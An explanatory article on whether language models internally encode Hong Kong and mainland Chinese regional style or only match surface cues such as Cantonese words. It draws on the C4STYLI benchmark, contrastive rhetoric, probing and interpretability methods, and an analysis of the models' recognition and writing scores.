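# Do large language models encode regional cultural style, or only match surface cues?

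## What is a regional cultural style, and where in a language model would one look for it?

A regional cultural style is a preference, common in one region, for certain ways of saying something, as distinct from what is said. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text written in many regions. They can often identify which region a text comes from, and they will write in a region's style on request. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether a model that does this represents the style internally or only responds to a few telltale words.

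The 1993 film *Sleepless in Seattle* has two Chinese titles. The mainland title, 西雅图夜未眠, stays close to the English and means "Sleepless Night in Seattle", while the Hong Kong title, 緣份的天空, means "The Sky of Destiny". *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair to illustrate C4STYLI, its test set of film titles and advertising slogans from Hong Kong (HK) and mainland China (CN).

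They define style as a choice among grammatical ways of expressing the same meaning. The Seattle titles fit that definition only loosely, since they name the same film for an audience but "The Sky of Destiny" does not mean "Sleepless Night in Seattle". Two slogans from the same test set fit better because both give the same warning against drink-driving. The mainland slogan is a balanced rule that translates as "If you drink, don't drive. If you drive, don't drink." The Hong Kong slogan, 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎, is a rhyming jingle about the crash, roughly "Drink Drunk, Crash to Pieces".

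Hong Kong and mainland texts also differ in ways that are not style in this sense. A surface cue is a local feature that reveals a text's region, such as a script, a dialect word or a place name. Hong Kong uses traditional characters and the mainland uses simplified ones, but software can convert one script into the other, and 緣份的天空 is still the Hong Kong title after conversion. Most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, and words such as 嘢 ("thing") or 真係 ("really") mark a sentence as Cantonese whatever its style. The Hong Kong title contains no such word, and a reader in Beijing can understand all of it. Wang and colleagues convert scripts to remove one surface cue, but Cantonese words remain among the most frequent words in their Hong Kong slogans, and English makes up about 12% of the wording there, compared with about 1.5% in the mainland slogans.

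Cultural knowledge is also different from style. Hong Kong audiences know *Sleepless in Seattle* as "The Sky of Destiny", a fact that a model can memorise like the name of a local dish. China Daily's *Sleepless in Seattle 西雅图夜未眠(精讲之三)* (2006), a lesson for learners of English, prints the mainland title beside the original. A model trained on such pages could match each title to its region without learning what makes either title typical. Much of the research on culture in language models concerns this kind of knowledge, or social values, and results about foods or norms do not automatically apply to style.

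### Region as a stand-in for culture

Wang and colleagues compared titles for 1,530 films, since one pair of titles cannot establish a regional preference. They translated each Chinese title back into English, then converted the translation and the original title into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect meaning. The distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they point the same way and grows as the meanings diverge. Hong Kong titles had an average distance of 0.617 from the originals, and mainland titles 0.447. The researchers left out films whose titles are identical in both places, so the gap is presumably smaller across all releases. They describe it as a tendency across the titles as a whole, too weak to determine where any single title comes from.

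In such a study, "Hong Kong style" in practice means the style of whatever came out in Hong Kong. Studies often use nationality as a similar stand-in for culture. For *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had models write children's stories for 193 nationalities. They call nationality an "imperfect" proxy for culture, but use it partly because countries provide the labels a classifier needs.

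A single regional label is convenient, but it averages over distributors in the same region who translate titles differently. Two Chinese styles are also too few, because Taiwan writes traditional characters, as Hong Kong does, but doesn't always share Hong Kong's taste in titles. South China Morning Post's *The language of film* rates the mainland and Taiwanese titles of *Vanilla Sky* as the most faithful. *Translation of Hollywood film titles*, a study of 2,472 films from 1989 to 2018, accordingly treats mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan as three regions.

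Regional styles also change over time. Hong Kong and mainland film titles have shown signs of becoming more similar in recent years, and for some films released around 2025, even human judges have little evidence for telling which region a title comes from. *Mickey 17* was titled "Number 17" on the mainland and "Mickey 17" in Hong Kong, so the Hong Kong title is the more literal one.

Genre causes a subtler difficulty. *Genre and Translation Style in Chinese Translation of Hollywood Blockbuster Movie Titles*, by Wong, Amini and Alipour, examines how a film's genre bears on its title in the two regions, but the difficulty grows when the comparison moves from titles to other kinds of writing. Wang and colleagues find that film titles in the two regions differ in how far they depart from the English original. Slogans have no original, and they differ partly in their use of modifiers, with about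 52 adjectives and adverbs per hundred nouns in Hong Kong and 35 on the mainland. Free translation in titles and heavier use of modifiers in slogans may both come from a single Hong Kong style, or they may equally be separate conventions of title translation and slogan writing.

### The dispute over national writing styles

Linguists have argued over this problem for decades. In 1966 the applied linguist Robert Kaplan founded contrastive rhetoric with a study of paragraphs in essays by foreign students writing in English. *New Directions in Contrastive Rhetoric* (Connor, 2002) summarises his claims that English essays develop in a straight line, speakers of Semitic languages pile up parallel clauses, speakers of what Kaplan called "Oriental" languages approach the point indirectly and reach it at the end, and speakers of Romance languages and Russian digress. These claims rested on the idea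 that writers carry the rhetorical habits of their first language into their second.

In *Interview with Dr. Ryuko Kubota* (Balyasnikova, 2015), Kubota, a professor of language education, recalls at first finding Kaplan's account convincing. Then Kubota taught Japanese to American graduate students in California. By Kaplan's account, they should have brought their linear logic with them, yet many of their Japanese essays lacked coherence and organisation. This is one teacher's observation, and the students may have organised their essays badly because they barely knew the language, as writers from any country tend to do. But that explanation weakens Kaplan's case more than Kubota's, because Kaplan's evidence also came from learners' essays. Some of what looked like national rhetoric may have been the ordinary disorder of second-language writing.

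Kubota and other critics charge the field with essentialism, which means treating a group as if it had one fixed nature that shows in every member. Vivian Zamel objected to describing cultures as "discrete, discontinuous, and predictable". Kubota added the political objection that contrasting East and West ends up presenting Western writing as superior. These criticisms don't imply that cultural differences are imaginary, as Kubota tells Balyasnikova directly. In *Toward critical contrastive rhetoric*, Kubota and Lehner (2004) want to reform the field so that it makes teachers and students more aware of culture and rhetoric.

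Later comparisons challenged Kaplan's picture of Chinese writing. In one described by Connor, Scollon and Scollon compared coverage of a single news story in eleven Hong Kong and three mainland newspapers, most in Chinese and some in English. Stories in both languages used the classical four-part Chinese structure, as well as inductive and deductive order. However, the English papers made clear who had said what, while the Chinese papers often did not. Another study found that twenty mainland sales letters were all linear. A third found that Hong Kong business letters in Chinese do delay the request, but attributed this to the relationship between writer and reader in that kind of deal, not to anything inherent in Chinese.

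Connor defends the field by arguing that some patterns hold across genres. In several kinds of document, Finnish writers introduce their topic late and say little about how the text is organised. A claim about a national style needs this sort of evidence, and there is not much of it. Connor also reports a case in which national differences shrank. In job application letters collected over ten years, Finnish, Flemish and American writers differed clearly at the start and much less by the end.

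The field is now called intercultural rhetoric, and its methods have become more rigorous. In *From Contrastive to Intercultural Rhetoric*, Moreno and Burgess (2026) discuss a comparison of English and Spanish research articles. Moreno matched each pair on type of study, section, subject area, period and variety of Spanish, so that differences in these would not be mistaken for cultural ones. Social scientists writing in Spanish promoted their own work less directly than those writing in English. The English articles also stated more often how the research could be applied, but this apparent national difference was partly disciplinary. Most of those statements came from psychology, sociology and education, and they were rare in business and economics in both languages.

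If texts labelled "Hong Kong" and "mainland" also differ in period, product or type of text, a classifier can separate them by those differences, which will then look like regional style. The film titles in C4STYLI are fairly well protected against this because every film appears once under each label, but the slogans are not, because they come from different brands and campaigns. The dispute also affects the standard against which models are judged. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, compare what they find inside a language model with the differences that contrastive rhetoric reports between English and Chinese academic prose, such as how often writers soften or emphasise a claim. If those differences belong to particular journals and decades, a model that fails to reproduce them has not necessarily missed a real style.

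### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Chinese, a token is often one character or a few. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers for 天空 ("sky") come to depend on the 緣份 ("destiny") that precedes it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Jackson and colleagues recorded hidden states at 35 layers of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model in which each hidden state has 2,560 numbers.

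The model uses its last hidden state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training mostly adjusts the model to give higher probability to the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Both a Cantonese particle and a general expectation that Hong Kong titles will depart from the English improve the prediction. The training objective does not reward relying on the general expectation over the particle when the particle is enough to predict the token.

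If a model encodes Hong Kong style, it does so as a pattern in its hidden states, not in a component with that label. The pattern may be clearer at some layers than at others. Earlier work that Jackson and colleagues review found local grammatical information mainly in lower layers and more abstract linguistic information in higher ones. So a dialect word and a rhetorical habit might show up at different layers.

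The usual instrument for finding such a pattern is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. To probe a whole title, researchers can average the hidden states of its tokens into one list *h*. A common type of probe, logistic regression, then computes

*p*(HK) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that best separate the labelled examples, while the language model stays unchanged. If the probe works, the region can be recovered from the hidden states, but the model may not use it. The region may also be just as recoverable from the words alone, so researchers train a surface-text baseline, a classifier given only words or characters, to check.

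Other methods change the text or the model's internal activity and observe the effect. An ablation removes part of either to see what depends on it. For example, Wang and colleagues shuffle a text's tokens, which destroys the word order but keeps the vocabulary. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. One could run the model on a request for a mainland title and again on a request for a Hong Kong title, copy a single layer's hidden states from one run into the other, and see whether the output switches to the other region's style.

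A steering vector is a direction, represented as a list of numbers, that researchers add to the hidden states while the model writes to push the output towards some property. The hidden state *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the steering vector and α sets the strength of the push. A simple way to get *v* is to subtract the average hidden state for mainland texts from the average for Hong Kong texts. Sparse autoencoders don't need texts labelled by region. They are separately trained tools that split each hidden state into a sum of directions, called features, with only a few of the many possible features active at a time. A researcher can read the texts that activate a feature and check whether they share a region or only a word.

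A model could correctly assign 緣份的天空 to Hong Kong for several reasons. It may have memorised the title. It may respond to 緣份 ("destiny"), if that word is more common in Hong Kong titles than in mainland ones. Telling regions apart by a few such words, with nothing more general behind them, is cue-matching. It may detect that the title omits Seattle and apply a rule of thumb about free and literal translation, which would work equally well for any two regions that differ in that respect. It may also encode the style, which means having an internal state that tracks a Hong Kong manner across different cues, topics and genres and that affects what the model writes. Imitation is no easier to interpret. A request for a Hong Kong title names the region, so a model can pick it up by label reading and attach a few stock associations to it. The output can be the same in all these cases, so further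 evidence is needed to tell which of them holds for a given model.

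## What separates encoding a style from matching surface cues?

A model that handles Hong Kong and mainland texts correctly may get from the prompt to the output by using a label, matching surface cues or encoding a style.

In label reading, the model relies on an explicit mention of the region. Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, to write slogans for the insurer China Life in each region's style. The mainland slogan promises "peace for a lifetime". The Hong Kong one, 中國人壽,守護香港每一家, includes the name of the requested region, promising to protect "every family in Hong Kong". Without 香港 and the traditional characters, little in the slogan would sound like Hong Kong.

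A model can match cues without an internal label for a region. Cantonese words such as 嘢 can each separately push its answer towards Hong Kong. This also happens inside the model, because a language model can only respond to 嘢 through its hidden states. One direction in those states may respond only to 嘢, which makes it an internal representation of the word. A probe for region could rely on that direction and score well on slogans, and the researcher might then report a detector for a Cantonese word as Hong Kong style.

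If a model encodes the style, three different cues would shift the same internal state in the same direction: the rhyme in 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎, the freedom of 緣份的天空, and a slogan full of adjectives. Changing that state directly would then change how the model judges all three.

### When does a hidden state represent a style?

Philosophers of cognitive science widely accept three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these conditions into tests for language models. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, without claiming that they define it.

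For the first condition Harding uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

Here *Z* is the region, *h* is the hidden state, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. With equal numbers of Hong Kong and mainland titles, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If knowing the hidden state leaves 0.4 bits of uncertainty on average, the hidden states carry 0.6 bits of information about the region. We can't compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's expected loss is never lower than it, so subtracting a good probe's expected loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a minimum for the information.

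Hidden states easily meet this condition. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree does nothing with it. Similarly, a hidden state that only detects 嘢 carries information about region.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information. Harding proposes changing the hidden state so that probes can no longer read the property from it, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a model predicts the verb after "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. Erasing the information about singular and plural should bring each to about 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output is worse, but the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

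The same reasoning applies to style. After the erasure, if a model is asked which region 緣份的天空 comes from, its answers should move towards an even split between the regions. If it is asked to write a Hong Kong title, it should produce one that could come from either region. If it starts misreading the plot or writing ungrammatical Chinese, the erasure has damaged something other than style.

It is difficult to change one property without changing others, because the same numbers in the model's state carry information about many properties. Researchers can train probes for the other properties and confirm that the probes' predictions barely change. For Hong Kong style, these properties would include Cantonese vocabulary, the share of English and the topic, all of which vary with region. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate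 which of the two the state represents. Anyone who claims to have found an encoded Hong Kong style therefore needs texts in which the style and its usual cues do not occur together, such as Hong Kong titles with no Cantonese or English.

To explain misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an early Google language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If it did so because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, correcting the part of speech in its hidden state should correct the judgement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model made a similar error when it assigned 挑戰者1號 ("Challenger 1"), the Hong Kong title of *Ready Player One*, to the mainland. If an incorrect internal state for style caused this error, pushing that state towards Hong Kong should fix the answer. But the error alone does not show that such a state exists. Wang and colleagues attribute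 it to an oversimplified rule that literal titles are from the mainland and free ones are from Hong Kong, which a model could misapply without any state for Hong Kong style.

Encoding a style also differs from detecting a cue in what counts as misrepresentation. Suppose someone inserts 嘢 into a slogan that is otherwise typical of the mainland. A detector for 嘢 would be right to respond, because the word is there. But a state that represents the overall style would be wrong if it switched to Hong Kong because of that one word.

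### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shares much of this framework but rejects two parts of it. One is Harding's view that a state represents region only relative to a task, such as sorting film titles. Yetman argues that this loses too much explanatory power. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how they get between any other two points in the city. By the same reasoning, a state that represents Hong Kong style should help to explain how a model sorts titles, sorts slogans and writes both. If it helped to explain only how the model sorts titles, it would be hard to distinguish from a list of title words.

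Harding fixes the task because this gives a standard for better and worse outputs and avoids the dispute over whether a model's states mean anything apart from human interpretation. In practice the two positions are compatible, since researchers can test one task at a time and claim an encoded style only if the same state passes the test in several tasks.

Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on the highways, while someone who reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost. So the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. A model could have the right internal state for 挑戰者1號 and still answer "mainland" because it attaches the wrong region to that state.

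This is a good reason not to infer misrepresentation from wrong answers. It is a weaker objection to the criterion itself, which only requires that a state *could* be wrong, and Yetman's faulty map is plainly wrong about the streets. Still, the philosophical paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also does without the criterion, which it treats as redundant in setting out conditions for belief.

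Yetman requires the state to enable robust behaviour rather than success at a task. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. Wang and colleagues report a case that badly fails this requirement. A model judged 馴狼紀 ("Taming the Wolf"), the Hong Kong title of *Alpha*, to be a creative adaptation in the Hong Kong manner when the prompt was in simplified characters, but a literal translation when it was in traditional characters. Hong Kong uses traditional characters, so even a simple association between script and region cannot explain the change.

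### Why information alone cannot settle the matter

Harding's information condition has a deeper problem than being easy to meet. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot add information about anything else. If *X* is a text, *Z* its region and *h*(*X*) the hidden states that a model computes from the text, then

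*I*(*Z*; *h*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *X*).

The model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure, so they can't contain any information about the region that isn't already in the text. This holds even though training has given the model facts about Hong Kong that appear nowhere in a title. The information in a text is measured by what an ideal reader could infer from it, and that reader already knows exactly how texts are distributed across the regions. Training can bring a model closer to what that reader could infer, but can't take it further.

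Pimentel and colleagues go further and assume that no two texts produce the same hidden states. One could then, in principle, recover the text from the hidden states, so nothing is lost and the two sides are equal. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For standard models of the kind behind chatbots, with random initial weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same hidden state, and their algorithm rebuilds the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. The guarantee can fail after deliberate changes such as quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

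The proof also applies to an untrained network with random weights, so that network contains as much information about Hong Kong style as a trained one, as measured by mutual information. Mutual information is therefore not what people mean when they say a model encodes a style.

A probe may work out a property from surface cues even if the model doesn't encode it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the model's hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe could have recovered the moves, learned the rules and computed the board itself, even if the model had no representation of the board. Researchers ruled this out by editing the model's state for a square, which changed its predicted moves to fit the edited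 board. The same worry applies to a probe for region, which could recover the words of a slogan and build its own list of Hong Kong vocabulary.

What can differ between a text and its hidden states is how easily a simple classifier can read the region. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise by limiting the observer to a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions:

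*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Z*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | ∅) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*).

Each *H*<sub>V</sub> is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can reach, without the text in the first term and with it in the second. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but most readers can use it only after decryption. Computation can therefore create *usable* information, although it can't create information in the ordinary sense.

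A language model might do something similar for style. It is hard to tell from a list of the words in 緣份的天空 that the title is a free translation, even with the English title alongside. If the model's layers represent how freely a title is translated as a single direction, a simple probe will find it and outperform the same kind of probe trained on the surface text.

Hidden states may add little to what the words alone reveal, though. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For identifying parts of speech, the hidden states gave more information in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they gave more in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. Most words can be assigned a part of speech without context, and many slogans may be just as easy to assign to a region.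 A high probe score therefore means little without this baseline. A refinement called conditional probing measures what hidden states add when the classifier already has the words.

Even a large gain would not prove that the model uses a direction, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats as a separate claim. For example, a direction for Hong Kong might help the model choose traditional characters without affecting how freely it translates a title.

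### Could a style be nothing more than many weak cues?

One can also take the deflationary view that a regional style is just a large collection of weak cues, so a model that has learned enough of them has learned the style. Wang and colleagues' own evidence for regional style consists largely of counts and ratios. Hong Kong titles favour words such as 無敵 ("invincible") and 神奇 ("magical"), so *King Arthur* became 王者無敵 ("King Invincible"). Mainland titles favour 总动员 ("mobilization") and 疯狂 ("crazy"). Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies on similar evidence. Its practitioners often attribute disputed texts by how frequently an author uses ordinary words, without needing a theory of the author's style.

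Weak cues also add up quickly. If the cues *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are independent and the two regions are equally likely beforehand, the odds that a text comes from Hong Kong are

*p*(HK | text) / *p*(CN | text) = ∏ *p*(*c*ᵢ | HK) / *p*(*c*ᵢ | CN).

Ten cues, each only 1.5 times as common in Hong Kong texts, together give odds of about 58 to 1 that a text is from Hong Kong. A model that combined hundreds of such cues could lose any one of them and still answer correctly. It would cope with unfamiliar topics, because ordinary words appear in texts on any topic, and it could write in the style by making each favoured word slightly more probable. Human readers who sense a Hong Kong style may be doing only this, in which case demanding more of a model would hold it to a standard that people don't meet either.

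Word counts miss some features of style. The two halves of the mainland slogan 喝酒不开车 开车不喝酒 contain the same five characters in a different order, so a word count doesn't capture the reversal. Someone who thinks models only match surface cues can count reversals as cues too, along with distance from the English title and anything else that proves relevant, but that view then rules nothing out, because any measurable property of a text qualifies as a cue.

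A style may consist of many cues, so a more useful test is whether the model's response extends to cues outside a given list. For example, researchers could train a probe only on film titles and test it on slogans for banks or vitamins, where a list of title words such as 无敌 and 总动员 would help little. If the probe still sorts the slogans by region when they share no telltale words with the titles, something in the hidden states connects the two sets of cues. The model may have linked them only because both occurred near the words "Hong Kong" in training, as a skeptic might argue. Even so, a shared state that responds to both would be an encoded style, provided it also affects the output, and the remaining disagreement would be only about what to call it.

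Tests on new material have exposed mistaken findings before. In a study of truth rather than style, described by Yetman, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden states of Meta's model LLaMA to separate true statements from false ones. The probes were right 72% to 97% of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same statements were negated, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently detected a feature that accompanied truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

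A probe's failure to transfer is harder to interpret for style than for truth. If a probe trained on film titles fails on slogans, the model may not encode a general Hong Kong style, or film titles and slogans may not share one. Testing transfer between closer genres, such as from film titles to television series titles, would be a fairer first test.

### What each account predicts

The predictions below assume that the model already performs well and that the texts are in a single script. Cue-matching here means relying on a few cues. A model that combined hundreds of weak cues would respond to the removal of cues much like a model that encodes the style. A better test would be whether its performance transfers to a genre with different cues. A single model may also use different methods for different tasks, such as using the label when it writes and matching cues when it sorts texts.

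| Test | Label reading | Cue-matching | Encoding a style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe compared with a surface-text baseline | Both succeed if the label is in the text; without it, the probe has no advantage | Little or no advantage for the probe | The probe does better, especially on texts without obvious cues |
| Removal of cues | No effect while the label remains; removing the label brings performance down to chance | A sharp fall once the few important cues are gone | A gradual decline, because other signs of the style remain |
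| Transfer to a new genre | Works wherever the label appears | Works only where the old cues recur | Works without shared cues, if the regional style itself spans both genres |
| Conflicting cues | The output follows the label | The output follows the strongest cue | The output follows the overall manner, even against a conspicuous word |
| Intervention on the hidden states | Changing the state for the label switches the region of the output | Changing the state for a cue affects that cue and judgements that rest on it | Changing one state shifts judgements and several features of the writing together, across genres, and leaves the meaning intact |

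## Can models recognise a regional style and write in it?

These tests are informative only if a model can already tell the two styles apart or write in them. Wang and colleagues measured both abilities in eighteen models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and SenseTime. Each model sorted film titles and slogans by region, then wrote new ones for a region named in the prompt.

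The 1,530 films come from Wikipedia and the film database TMDb. The 2,837 slogans, 1,976 from Hong Kong and 861 from the mainland, come from company websites, social media and videos of advertisements. When a video had no usable subtitles, the researchers ran speech recognition on the soundtrack and checked the transcripts by hand. Titles average about five characters and slogans about 48, so many of the "slogans" are closer to short scripts.

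Hong Kong titles stray further from the English than mainland ones and heighten the emotion more. Measured with VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative an English text is, the strength of feeling rose by 0.111 on average from the original title to the Hong Kong one, and by 0.052 to the mainland one. When the researchers split the texts by period, the lowest Hong Kong value was above the highest mainland value, both on these measures and on the slogans' use of English and modifiers. So there is a regional difference for models to recognise, at least across many texts.

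### Sorting texts by region

The recognition test used 520 films and 550 slogans. The model saw each film's title with its English title and a plot summary, and each slogan with its brand, product and year. Each prompt had four versions, in simplified or traditional characters and with or without three worked examples, and the scores below are averages over all four. Wang and colleagues describe the traditional versions as Cantonese prompts, but the ones they print are in standard written Chinese.

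Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did best on titles, with 80% correct, and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B did best on slogans, with 83%. Two human judges reached 90% and 93%. Meta's Llama-3-8B got 53.5% of titles right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues found only 17 titles and 30 slogans that were hard even for humans to place, so ambiguous texts explain little of the gap between models and people. The researchers suggest that slogans are easier for models because they are longer and offer more clues.

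These scores don't show what the models knew beforehand, because the prompts describe both styles in detail. The title prompt states that mainland titles tend towards word-for-word translation and that Hong Kong titles often rewrite the original heavily. The slogan prompt lists Cantonese expressions, mixed Chinese and English, and puns as signs of Hong Kong, and four-character phrases and a formal tone as signs of the mainland. A model could do fairly well just by matching each text to the surface cues in the prompt.

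The lists also cast doubt on how Wang and colleagues interpret the errors. They criticise models for reducing titles to a choice between literal and free translation, but the prompt recommends that rule. They also report that every model wrongly attributed a Hong Kong investment fund's slogan to the mainland. The slogan, 進退之間,如何攻守兼利?, asks how to achieve "both growth and protection" between advancing and retreating. Wang and colleagues see Hong Kong wit in its military metaphor and attribute the mistake to a stereotype of mainland advertising as abstract and grand. But the slogan contains no Cantonese or English and has two four-character phrases, so a model following the prompt would probably choose the mainland. Running the test without the descriptions would show how much the models already know.

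Individual answers can also change while the total score stays about the same, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. Changing the script reversed one model's reading of 馴狼紀, the Hong Kong title of *Alpha*, but changing the script or adding examples moved accuracy by only about four percentage points on average.

### How a favourite label distorts accuracy

Accuracy combines Hong Kong recall and mainland recall, which can differ greatly. Hong Kong recall is the share of Hong Kong texts that a model labels as Hong Kong, and mainland recall is the share of mainland texts that it labels as mainland.

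| | Titles: HK recall | Titles: CN recall | Titles: accuracy | Slogans: HK recall | Slogans: CN recall | Slogans: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.529 | 0.841 | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.920 | 0.819 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.553 | 0.846 | 0.700 | 0.571 | 0.979 | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | 0.847 | 0.642 | 0.745 | 0.542 | 0.900 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.083 | 0.991 | 0.547 | 0.459 | 0.943 | 0.746 |
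| Gemma-3-27b | 0.800 | 0.416 | 0.604 | 0.567 | 0.925 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.769 | 0.606 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.887 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.910 | 0.687 | 0.799 | 0.651 | 0.919 | 0.810 |
| SenseChat-5-Cantonese | 0.752 | 0.494 | 0.623 | 0.164 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Two human judges | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.933 |

Google's Gemma-3-12b identified 99% of mainland titles because it labelled about 95% of all titles as mainland. The larger Gemma-3-27b leaned towards Hong Kong. DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned towards the mainland when it answered without reasoning first and towards Hong Kong when it reasoned. On titles, eleven of the eighteen models had higher recall for Hong Kong. On slogans, seventeen had higher recall for the mainland, including SenseChat-5-Cantonese, which was built for Cantonese but recognised only 16% of Hong Kong slogans.

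The prompts may explain part of this switch. A title that departs from the English fits their description of Hong Kong, while a slogan without Cantonese, English or wordplay fits their description of the mainland. A single internal state for Hong Kong style would not by itself explain why a model favours one region for titles and the other for slogans.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a preference for one answer from the ability to tell two things apart. Its measure of that ability is

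*d*′ = *z*(HK recall) + *z*(CN recall),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses scores zero, however strongly they favour one label. Applied to Wang and colleagues' title results, the formula gives Gemma-3-12b about 0.98 and Gemma-3-27b about 0.63, so the model with the lower accuracy separates the regions better. On slogans DeepSeek-V3.2 overtakes Qwen2.5-32B, with 2.2 against 1.9. These are rough values, since the recalls are averages over four prompts, but the human judges are well ahead at about 2.5 on titles and 3.0 on slogans.

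If a model tends to choose one label, its accuracy also depends on the share of texts from each region. About 70% of all the slogans are from Hong Kong, but the accuracies and recalls of most models are consistent only if Hong Kong supplied about 41% of the slogans in the test. Random selection would be very unlikely to produce such a difference, which raises the accuracy of models that tend to choose the mainland label. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 47.9% of Hong Kong slogans and 97.3% of mainland ones, for an accuracy of 79%. With the same recalls and 70% Hong Kong slogans, it would have scored about 63%.

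Language models have this problem with labels in general. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, divides how often models assign a label by how often people do. The ratio was 0.25 for sarcasm and 0.20 for hateful content, while the models overused labels such as "other" and "neutral". One remedy, which *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends to labels of several tokens, is to measure the preference on an input without content and divide by it:

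*p*′(HK | text) ∝ *p*(HK | text) / *p*(HK | blank).

If a model answers "mainland" 80% of the time when the title is blank, the correction requires stronger evidence for that answer when the title is real. Wang and colleagues report no such correction, so their accuracies may understate how well some models separate the styles.

### Writing for a region

For the writing task, the models received the same background information and a target region, but no worked examples, because some models had relied heavily on them. A classifier judged which region each text resembled. By this measure, eleven of the eighteen models succeeded with Hong Kong titles more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored highest at 93.6%. Slogans were harder, with most scores between 45% and 65%.

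DeepSeek-V3.2 translated *Materialists* for the mainland as 物质主义者, which means "Materialists", and for Hong Kong as 紐約愛情選擇題, "A New York Love Dilemma". The Hong Kong title obviously draws on the plot, in which a young matchmaker in New York chooses between two men. The model's slogans had no such simple formula. Many relied on naming the region, as the China Life slogan did with 香港 ("Hong Kong"), and Wang and colleagues found little of Hong Kong's humour in them.

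The percentages for writing hide a preference too. When asked for Hong Kong titles, the small Gemma-3-4b wrote ones that the classifier accepted 82.8% of the time. When asked for mainland titles it succeeded only 21.5% of the time, which means that the classifier assigned the other 78.5% to Hong Kong. Naming a different region in the request changed the outcome by about four percentage points. A fairer measure of control is

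*p*(judged HK | asked for HK) − *p*(judged HK | asked for CN).

DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode does best on titles by this measure, with a difference of 70 points. The differences on slogans range from 6 points for Qwen3-8B to 32 for Gemma-3-27b.

Wang and colleagues conclude that recognition and production are decoupled, meaning that a model good at one is not necessarily good at the other. GPT-4.1 seems a clear example, since it was the best at writing Hong Kong titles but recognised only 53% of real ones. Across all eighteen models, the rank correlation between Hong Kong recall on titles and success at writing Hong Kong titles is about 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But both rankings partly reflect which region each model favours. Ranking the models by overall accuracy and by control instead gives a correlation of about 0.84 for titles. This removes most of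 the evidence that the two abilities are decoupled for titles, though it doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, because larger models may do everything better.

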